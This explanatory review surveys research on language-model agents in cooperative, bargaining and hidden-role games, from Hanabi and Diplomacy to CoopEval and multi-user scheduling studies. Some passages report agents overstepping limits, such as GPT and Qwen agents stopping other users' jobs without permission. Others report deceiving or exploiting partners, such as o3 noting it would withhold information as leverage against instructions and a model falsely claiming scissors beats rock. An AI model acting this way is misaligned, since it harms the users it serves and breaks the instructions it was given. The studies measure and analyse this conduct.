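Chirra and colleagues gave some coding agents a written guide to these conventions. They then tested all the methods with two kinds of unfamiliar partner: bots trained on human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-group conventions.

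| Method | Same run | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
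| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra's program combined with RL | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Inter-seed cross-play scores can overstate how well agents cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Separate runs of PPO with high entropy cooperated almost perfectly with one another but scored only 4.41 with the convention-following bot. The runs had learned a compatible way to play that the bot did not share.

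Comparing the same model's scores with and without the guide roughly measures the gain from structure. With the convention-following bot, the guide added 7.9 points for GPT-6 Astra and 5.4 for Claude Fable 5.1. But Claude's score with the bots trained on human games fell by 1.2, perhaps because those bots used other conventions. The guide also hurt weaker models that couldn't turn it into working code. GPT-5.6 Luna's score when paired with itself fell from 13.8 to 1.5.

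The strongest RL methods still did better when partners came from the same method. To combine the two approaches, Chirra and colleagues trained a PPO policy with high entropy to minimise

L = L_SP − 0.2 · E[ log π(a_code | τ) ].

The first term is the usual self-play objective, written as a loss. In the second, a_code is the move the language model's program would make, and π(a_code | τ) is the probability the policy assigns to this move after the history τ. The policy learns from its own games, but the second term penalizes it for departing from the program's conventions.

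The combined policy scored 24.14 across separate runs, slightly below high-entropy PPO's 24.43, but it did better than any other method with both kinds of bot. In games with four or five players, though, GPT-6 Astra's program did slightly better alone than combined with RL when playing with the convention-following bot.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hayler and colleagues found that language-model agents failed even in tiny games, while Chirra and colleagues found that they beat RL in complicated ones. Chirra's group used newer models and let them revise their programs. They also tested three of these models with only one attempt to write a program. The table shows cross-play scores from two of the ten games.

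| Method | Demo Cook, simple: single attempt, revised | Yokai, nine cards with perfect memory: single attempt, revised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56, 85 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88, 174 | 3.6, 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 151, 191 | 5.7, 7.3 |
| Best RL method | 112 | 4.8 |

GPT-6 Astra beat the best RL method without any revision, here and in seven of the other eight games. GPT-5.6 Sol needed revision to beat it in Demo Cook, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell short even with revision. So the newer models explain much of the change. Revision also helped, with higher scores than a single attempt in 25 of 30 comparisons. The benefit seems to come from watching the program play, because the first program a model submitted from its workspace, before any feedback, beat the single attempt in only eight of the 30.

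The games also differ. An Overcooked V2 episode gives partners many chances to notice and correct a misunderstanding, but Cat & Dog ends after one guess. The simple Grounded Coordination kitchen is closest to Cat & Dog, because the informed cook can give up points to share the truth. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt programs scored 130 there both with partners from the same run and with partners from separate runs, so they evidently did not depend on a private signal. When the same model chose moves directly in Cat & Dog, it nearly always used the ambiguous light. So how a model plays, or how researchers present the game, matters as well as how capable the model is. Nobody has yet run the newer coding agents on the nine small games, which would be the obvious test.

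### What the RL baselines lacked

Most of the RL scores for Overcooked V2 and all of those for Yokai came from the papers that introduced the games. For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues ran trained policies that other researchers had published. The Overcooked V2 comparison has an important gap because it omits OBL and high-entropy PPO, the two methods that did best across separate runs in Hanabi. Gessler and colleagues expected OBL to do well in the Grounded Coordination kitchens by learning to use the button. They also used a fairly small collection of partners for Fictitious Co-Play and thought a larger one might help.

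Only the language models could read the task description, so they knew from the start what the button did and that their partners would be strangers. An RL agent had to discover the button by trial and error. A standard RL agent also could not use the Hanabi guide. Earlier researchers had hand-coded H-group conventions into an RL system, but the comparison does not include that system. The combined policy shows that RL can learn the conventions once someone has written them as a program for it to imitate.

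The language models may also have known the games already, so Chirra and colleagues gave them a quiz. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 kitchens or explain what made them difficult. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model could draw one exactly. GPT-6 Astra, at least, probably didn't get its Overcooked scores by remembering solutions.

Hanabi is different, because the models recalled 83% to 89% of the material in the quiz on the H-group conventions. This could be why, even without the guide, they did so much better than RL agents when paired with the convention-following bot. Separate runs of a language model also share all their training, which may lead them to the same choices, as with alphabetical order in Tiny Hanabi Fixed. People also rely on shared background when they cooperate with strangers, but RL agents that start from random weights have none.

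Two new kitchens provide a better check than the quiz, since no model could have seen them before. In Block Grid, PPO scored 90 with partners from the same run and 31 with partners from separate runs, while GPT-6 Astra scored 74 and 66. In Pipeline Cook, PPO scored 80 and 36, and GPT-6 Astra scored 81 and 77. PPO was at least as good as GPT-6 Astra at the cooking in Block Grid, so its low score with strangers there came from a failure to cooperate rather than a lack of skill. But the only RL method tested in these kitchens was ordinary self-play, which is not designed to prepare agents for strangers.

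## Bargaining, alliances and hidden roles

In Overcooked and Hanabi, players know that their partners share their goal. In many other games, players have to work out who is on their side or persuade others to join them. AdaSociety's Negotiation game has a mild version of this problem, because the rules enforce any split the agents agree on. In the board game Diplomacy, promises are not binding, and in hidden-role games such as Werewolf, some players are secretly opponents.

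### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War and compete for supply centres, the territories that count towards victory. Each turn, the players negotiate and then all submit their orders at once. The powers start out roughly equal, so a player needs an ally whose units can support its attacks to get ahead, but that ally can promise support and then attack the player instead.

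Meta's *CICERO* (2022) presents the first program to play this game at human level with the talks included. Cicero had two main parts, a planner that used RL and a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. A turn went roughly as follows:

1. Cicero predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. The planner looked for orders that would be worth more to each player, given what the others would probably do. It also tried to stay close to the first prediction, so that it kept modelling people and not perfect players.
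3. The language model turned the resulting plan into messages. If the plan had England supporting France into Burgundy, Cicero, as France, would ask England for that support.
4. Filters threw out messages that were nonsensical, unwise or inconsistent with the plan.

Meta had fine-tuned Cicero's language model on more than 40,000 human games. Imitation alone would have made Cicero easy to deceive. For example, if another player wrote that it was glad Cicero had agreed to leave Paris, an imitator might leave even if this were a blunder, because in the human games such messages appeared only after a real agreement. Cicero's planner protected it from this trick by also evaluating the move.

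*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than once. Meta attributed much of this to Cicero's use of language. But a planner chose the moves that the messages were about, and good moves alone might explain the scores.

### Winning without persuading

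In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this by restricting or replacing messages in 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero. Four of the copies were always silent. The other three could talk normally in 60 games and could send only messages about moves in another 60. In the remaining 60, the system replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The better of the two meaningful channels added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

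This comes close to measuring the gain from structure, because the player and the board stay the same whether or not the channel works. The gain was about zero. But copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games with two to four people and Cicero in the remaining seats. People entered their planned orders before each round of talks, and the researchers logged Cicero's plans. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient's final orders included the suggested move and the original plan did not.

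| Who made the suggestion | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It played 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally skilled. The supply centres are better evidence that it was the stronger player. As Austria, it averaged 7.9 centres and people averaged 1.0, though as Italy, Cicero and people did about equally well.

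Cicero won most of its games but changed few players' minds, perhaps partly because they distrusted it. The players knew that they were playing with a computer and became good at spotting it. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, although the researchers detected fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by the human players.

### General models at the same board

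By 2025, ordinary language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without any training in it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that describes each unit's surroundings, lists the legal orders and keeps a private diary for each player. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Larger models generally did better, but the game engine still rejected 6% to 14% of orders. Devstral-Small won three of ten games as France with plain instructions and nine of ten when the instructions urged it to attack.

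Duffy and colleagues then removed the talks for two of the best models, OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2. The score adds up years survived, supply centres and a bonus for winning early. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without talks but by only 0.65 with them, a lead that could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their land. If so, o3 did respond to its ties, and they hurt its score. But Kimi-K2 may instead have gained more from talking, and we can't tell from the gap between their scores which model changed.

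None of these models played against Cicero. The fine-tuned model in *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) did, and it surpassed Cicero using 1.5% as much training data. It learned which orders to give, one unit at a time, so this is another result about moves and provides little evidence about alliances.

Language models also turned down most offers of peace in the two-player war game described in *Age of LLM* (2026), accepting one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. This may not be a failure of diplomacy, because the scoring makes peace unattractive. A win is worth 3 points, and peace is worth 1 point to each side. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever its chance of winning is above one in three. If fighting on also always produces a winner, at least one player has an even chance or better, so two players who judged their positions correctly would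 never both want peace.

### Secrets, votes and bribes

*SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) compared ten models in 22 games, from the prisoner's dilemma to Werewolf. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't describe the best models of 2026. Each model played only against the others. In hidden-role games, one model filled all the seats on a team.

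GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o ranked highest overall, but no model was best in every game. Qwen3-1.7B ranked last overall but first in three games. A model could also be much better on one side of a game than on the other. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage missions, Qwen2.5-3B had a middling rating of 1,050 as the spies and the lowest rating of all, 603, as the players trying to find them.

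Many models revealed secrets they were supposed to keep. In Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a clue meant to show knowledge of the word without revealing it. The players then discuss who the outsider is and vote. If caught, the outsider can still win by guessing the word. Half of the models gave the word itself as their clue, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. In Spyfall, a similar game, six models named the secret location in 19% to 82% of their games.

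The stronger models also revealed the secret word, but later in the game. GPT-5-mini never used the word as a clue but named it during the discussion in 70% of its games. In one game, its players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then explained that they all pointed to rugby. When a player had named the word in the discussion, a caught outsider guessed it 63% of the time, compared with 15% when nobody had. The prompt listed the outsider among the participants in the discussion but included no warning that the outsider could read what the other players wrote.

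He et al. also checked whether agents voted for the right players. In Werewolf, GPT-5-mini's villagers cast 77% of their daytime votes for a werewolf, compared with 43% for random voting. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance. Qwen3-1.7B's rate was only 16%, so the discussion may have misled it.

### Poor detectives or lost crewmates?

In *SocialGrid*, Shindo, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bad reasoning from bad navigation, using a grid world modelled on the video game Among Us. Crewmates walk between rooms to complete tasks, while hidden impostors sabotage the work and eliminate crewmates. Players vote on whom to throw out without any discussion, so each has to rely on what it has seen. An agent can vote badly because it reasons badly or because it got stuck in a corner and saw nothing. A team can also vote well and still lose because its members can't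 find their way around.

To test movement alone, Shindo and colleagues removed the impostors. GPT-OSS-120B, the best of the open models they tested, completed only about half of its tasks. It completed all of them when a pathfinding program, the Planning Oracle, added a suggested best next action to its prompt. The other models also improved with the oracle.

The social test kept the oracle on and put five crewmates controlled by one model against two impostors controlled by another. Of the crewmates' votes, 29.9% went to an impostor, while choosing at random among the six other players would have picked one 33% of the time. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

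The impostors won about 93% of the games, but Shindo and colleagues attribute this largely to crewmates running out of time, even with directions. The accuracy of the votes is a much better measure of social reasoning, though navigation can also affect it. Most models followed the suggested routes inefficiently, and a crewmate that takes detours may miss evidence. Giving every model the same recorded observations and asking for its vote would remove this difference in evidence.

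### Pokémon specialists

Pokémon battles test general language models directly against specialists. Two players choose moves at the same time, and each knows only part of the other's team. Neither player has anyone to ally with, so the battles test how well a player reads an opponent, not how it uses social ties. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from a competition held in the second half of 2025 with more than 100 teams.

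The organisers' specialists were neural networks that had learned from millions of human and self-play battles. A harness helped their language models by describing the battle in words and searching a few moves ahead, and the model evaluated the resulting positions. An earlier version of this design, *PokéChamp* (2025), had played at the level of the top 10% to 30% of human players. The organisers also offered a setting with almost unlimited time to think, because the normal 60 to 90 seconds per turn was too short for the language models.

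The specialists still won easily. Of the 16 places in the final tournaments, 13 went to entrants that had built on the organisers' RL agents, one to a separate RL agent and two to a search program. The language models dated from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since. In *VGC-Bench*, Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained specialist agents that could beat a professional when both sides used one fixed team. But as the researchers added more teams, the method that had done best with one team produced agents that played worse and were easier to exploit.

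Werewolf doesn't suit such a contest, because a player has to talk and an RL policy that starts from random weights can't. Specialist Werewolf agents are therefore language models with RL added. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, describe one from 2024 that uses RL only to choose among candidate actions and two from 2025 that use it to train the language model itself. General models mostly compete with one another. Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to their public rankings in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash took the top places, according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*.

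### What an Elo rating leaves out

SocialGym and SocialGrid rank models by Elo, a system that comes from chess. The chance that player A beats player B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A rating lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and 200 points means 76%. Researchers fit the ratings to the record of who beat whom, so unlike raw win rates, the ratings account for some players facing stronger opponents. One language-model agent won 49% of its battles on Pokémon's public ladder, but *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the ladder matches players of similar strength, so almost everyone there wins about half the time.

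A rating is based only on results, so it can't show how a player got them. In Chameleon, an outsider that guesses the word because its opponents have said it gets the same credit as one that works it out from subtle clues. If every model in the pool learned to avoid saying the word, the outsiders' ratings would fall even though they played exactly as before. Similarly, Cicero did almost as well with scrambled messages, so a rating based on its wins would have barely changed when it lost its main social tool.

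Elo also ignores the margin of victory. If a refusal leaves both players with nothing, a player offered 40 of 100 tokens gets a draw by refusing and a defeat by accepting, even though accepting earns 40 tokens. In SocialGym's bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half of the tokens, while GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers.

In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants can bribe an inspector to let their bags through. Inspectors earned an average of 3.96 gold from accepting a bribe and 3.16 from inspecting a bag. But a smuggler who got through gained about 5 gold relative to the inspector, and the game ranks players by gold. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe and ranked first. A measure such as AdaSociety's normalised reward would favour the models that accepted bribes.

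### Ordinary RL makes cooperative models greedy

A general model and a specialist differ in so many ways that a contest between them can't show what either one lacks. Testing a single language model before and after RL training is a much cleaner comparison. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for several small open models in two-player games.

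In the game Trust and Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, then both state how many coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each.

The players do best if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. This produces 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each, since both hold the winning hand equally often. If both always ask for everything, they produce 55 points, or 27.5 each. A player with the losing hand still gains 5 points by asking for everything, while its partner loses 50.

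Piche and colleagues first used ordinary RL, in which each player learns to increase its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B to hide which game it was, every model cooperated some of the time at first and ended in mutual defection. In Trust and Split, the agents honestly told each other their hands but then both asked for all the coins, so the information had no effect on the division.

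A seven-billion-parameter model also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, which did not learn during the experiment. Sometimes the learning model claimed that scissors beats rock and proposed a split in its own favour, and GPT-5 nano accepted. Piche and colleagues present this as a weakness of advanced models, but GPT-5 nano is small and ran at low reasoning effort.

### A reward for returning favours

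Their remedy is Advantage Alignment, which changes how much the algorithm reinforces each action. Ordinary RL uses only the agent's own advantage, A₁, as PPO does. Advantage Alignment replaces this at step t with

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

where A₂ is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the effect and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the algorithm favours actions that help the other player. If it has gone badly, the algorithm favours actions that hurt the other player.

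In an example with the values used for the prisoner's dilemma, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, cooperating now costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 2. If the agent's advantage in the one previous round was 2, the total is −1 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.62, so cooperation becomes more likely. If it was −2, the total is −2.62, and cooperation becomes less likely.

The trained agents learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, copying the other player's last move. In a version of the splitting game without messages, they earned about 86% of what full cooperation would have and lost little against greedy players. But in that game, a single greedy move could end cooperation permanently.

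In Trust and Split, Piche and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment agents with agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards. The agents trained on the summed reward earned the maximum with each other, but greedy partners took everything from them. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with cooperators and almost always defected against defectors. A new agent trained against one of them found no way to exploit it and learned to cooperate instead. The Advantage Alignment agents clearly treated a partner according to what it had done for them, though only in a game with two players and no choice of partner.

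### Training on wins and losses

Hidden-role games offer a simpler reward, because the rules decide who wins. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, gave a model 1 point when its side won and 0 when it lost. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. One likely cause is that a player can reason well and still lose because of someone else's vote.

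It worked better to reward models for a narrower skill, identifying who was on which side from part of a game's transcript. One small model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon, a game much like Resistance, and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. This test also avoids SocialGrid's problem with movement, because every model reads the same kind of record.

He, Li and colleagues had more success training on wins and losses in November 2026. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the winners of 292 games played by stronger models. Then they used RL, with the model in one seat, fixed copies of the imitation-trained model as its teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B as the opposing team. The model played each deal of roles eight times, and the algorithm compared those eight results, so the luck of the deal did not affect the comparison. The imitation stage and the repeated deals may explain why the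 method worked here, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

The table shows how often Qwen3-4B beat Gemma-3-27B in the three games used for training and in three it had not trained on.

| Stage | Trained games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Written strategy guide in the prompt | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 RL updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
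| After 240 RL updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation helped only in the games the model had practised, while RL also helped in new games. But the 54.4% figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose to stop at 180 updates after seeing the results in the new games. A second run of the same training scored 38.1% in the new games after 180 updates, slightly worse than the imitator. Ten runs with a lighter version of the method averaged 45.8%, so a gain of about six points over imitation is a safer estimate.

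The gains that carried over were mostly in finding hidden opponents. In the unseen games, the share of votes cast against a hidden opponent rose from 47% after imitation to 64% after 180 updates. In Werewolf, the player who can inspect others revealed its findings more often, and villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds instead of 35%. Across the six games, the model's win rate on the side searching for hidden opponents rose from 40.8% to 57.2% against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against before.

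When the model played the hidden side, RL raised its win rate against Gemma-3-27B, its training opponent, from 51.9% to 74.4%, but its win rate against Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 37.5%. The model had learned to tell fewer outright lies and to accuse innocent players more often, which seems to have worked mainly against Gemma. Ratings in other kinds of game hardly changed, except that the smallest and largest of the three models trained this way also improved at bargaining.

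The trained model's better voting may also depend partly on having copies of itself as teammates. In these tests, copies of the model made up its whole team, and they often repeated one another's messages almost word for word before voting together. Copies of one model can agree in this way without much judgement about whom to trust. Testing the model with teammates from other developers would show how much of the improvement remains.

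## Experiments that change the structure around the agents

The most direct way to measure the gain from structure is to keep the model and the task the same and change the ties among the agents. Most studies of this kind have no RL baseline. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to one reason. Developers have to build an RL agent for a particular set of rules, so it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under different rules, while a language model can read the new ones. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem in *SocialJax* by training the same algorithm afresh under each sharing rule. Without such retraining, a study can show how much language models gain from a structure, but not whether RL agents would gain more.

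### Fixed neighbours

In an early experiment, Han and colleagues (2024) had language models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and changed only who played with whom. Players either kept the same neighbours in a fixed network or had no fixed neighbours in a well-mixed group. People tend to cooperate more in fixed networks, where defectors keep meeting the neighbours they have exploited and cooperators keep benefiting from one another. The models instead cooperated more in well-mixed groups.

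This finding is mainly of historical interest because it concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. CoopEval has the closest newer comparison, between agents that keep the same partner and agents that get a new one every round.

### Four remedies for one dilemma

CoopEval tests four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. None of them removes the option to defect or adds reward from outside. The version of the prisoner's dilemma in the benchmark shows how they work. A player's points depend on both choices:

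| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting earns 1 point more. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, although they could have had 2.

The first mechanism, repetition, keeps the same partners together. After each round, the game continues with probability δ. In the main experiments δ was 0.8, so a match lasted five rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. If the player always cooperates, it can expect 2/(1 − δ) = 10 points. If it defects from the start, it gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + δ/(1 − δ) = 7 points. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is at least ½.

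With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's record. If strangers punish defectors, the same calculation applies. However, a player who defects to punish someone also gets a bad record, unless others can see that the partner deserved it. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested one version that shows only the partner's past games and another that also shows the past games of the partner's earlier partners.

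In mediation, players can let a mediator choose for them, and they know its rule in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player who delegates alone. The points become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than the other choices, and it is the best choice if the partner delegates.

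A contract changes the players' points by requiring payments between them. If each defector must pay its partner 2 points, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 for defecting. A player facing a defector gets 0 + 2 = 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, since two defectors' payments cancel out. Cooperation is better in both cases, and any payment above 1 point would have the same effect.

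Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation under all four mechanisms if the game is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, players see the longer history. But universal defection is also stable, because players can reject a contract or ignore a mediator. The theory therefore can't predict which mechanism will work best in practice.

### Contracts work, reputations hardly do

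The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximize its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a three-player public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more gradually replace the others.

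| Mechanism | Average payoff | Gain over no mechanism | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | – | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer history | 0.23 | 0.16 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | 0.25 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The third column shows the gain from structure. With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time, so they weren't cooperating by default the way GPT-4 seems to have done in AdaSociety. With contracts, they got most of the benefits of full cooperation.

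Weaker models account for much of the gap between contracts and mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was clearly the best choice. After selection reduced the number of these weaker models, the two mechanisms did equally well.

Contracts were best for the group as a whole, but not for every model. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under contracts, compared with 0.86 under mediation.

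Reputation failed because it works only if a good record earns better treatment, and the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. The longer history made things worse, although in theory it should help players tell a punisher from an ordinary defector. The models could read the records but didn't use them to reward good behaviour.

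Models did much better with a fixed partner than with changing ones, the reverse of the pattern Han and colleagues found. CoopEval differs from their experiment in using pairs rather than a network and in showing players their new partners' records, but its results suggest that newer models can benefit from a lasting tie. It is less clear whether their choices depend on how long the tie will last. In the prisoner's dilemma, changing δ between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to the results with repetition. All these values are above ½, so cooperation was worthwhile each time. Setting δ to 0.3 would show whether the models cooperate less when cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

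### Agreements the models wrote themselves

The players in CoopEval also designed their own mediators and contracts. Each player proposed one, all voted, and they then played the game under the winning proposal, which each player could decline to use.

Their contracts were often good. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did, as did 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, and most models succeeded between 50% and 67% of the time. But a group needs only one good proposal, if its members recognize it. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval between 70% and 90% of the time.

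Agreeing on contracts is an easy form of building structure, the third skill that the carpenters and miners needed. It's easy because the players were told that contracts existed and were each asked to write one, and the game enforced whatever they accepted. In AdaSociety's Negotiation game, agents also had to find a partner.

### When helping costs nothing

Contracts and mediators deal with conflicts of interest. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict to see whether agents would help one another when they lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each hold some of 100 pieces of information. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces. A public directory shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks without limit. Each agent is instructed to maximize the group's total revenue,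 but the game credits each task's revenue only to the agent that submits it.

The obvious best policy is to ask for everything needed, answer every request and submit at once. A program that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight models, all from 2025, completed between 6% and 79% as many.

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system sent all the requests, a low score pointed to agents that didn't share. When it answered all the requests, a low score pointed to agents that asked for too little or failed to submit. Separately, they tried two remedies, a written protocol that spelled out the best policy and a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent. The table shows five of the models. The first three columns give scores as a percentage of the best policy's, and the last two show the change from the model's ordinary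 score.

| Model | Ordinary | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | With protocol | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |

o3's problem does seem to have been unwillingness to share information. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, as in "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum.

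Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols roughly double the output of models that lack competence, while small bonuses help those that withhold information. Their figures support only the claim about bonuses. The protocol helped GPT-5-mini and o3 most, though both had done almost perfectly when the system answered their requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shared readily but was poor at asking and submitting, improved by only 21%. The likely explanation is that the protocol addressed sharing as much as procedure, since it told agents to send whatever others requested.

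The results for o3-mini also raise doubts about the division into unwilling and incompetent models. In the ordinary game it answered 95% of requests and completed half of the possible tasks. With automatic requests its score fell to 17%. An unwilling model would have refused to share in both cases, so the large number of automatic requests may itself have disrupted o3-mini's play.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

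In ordinary work, an agent usually acts for somebody, and that person's wishes may clash with other people's. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared two ways of serving such a group. Either one agent, the coordinator, serves everyone, or each person has an agent of their own. The underlying model is the same in both cases. They tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 77 scenarios across four environments:

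- Researchers share an overnight budget of computing tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- Programmers share a queue for merging their code before a release.
- Patients with urgent problems call a clinic whose calendar is full.
- Friends share a food order or a trip booking.

The first, third and fourth environments make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. In all four, teams of separate agents did worse than the coordinator, even when the agents could message one another. The table shows results as a percentage of the best possible, first for Opus 5 and then for Claude Sonnet 5. It leaves out the shared orders and bookings, where the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

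| Environment | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64, 32 | 30, 12 | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Merge queue | 92, 93 | 81, 78 | 97, 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3, 74.2 | 70.5, 65.3 | 95.3, 91.8 |

The coordinator sees every request in a single conversation, and nobody can overrule it. Both are advantages, so the gap between the columns reflects the combined effect of scattered information and divided authority.

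With the token budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Unlike the free-riders in OpenSocialJax, an idle agent here gains nothing, because its own user's jobs don't run. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores than those without, so an average score would hide the harm to the users whose jobs were affected.

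Messages did not always help in the clinic. On the episodes that both kinds of team played, Opus 5 agents that could message one another succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for agents that couldn't. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5. In scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, some agent eventually held all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases the team missed. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

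### Leaders, priorities and a locked checkout

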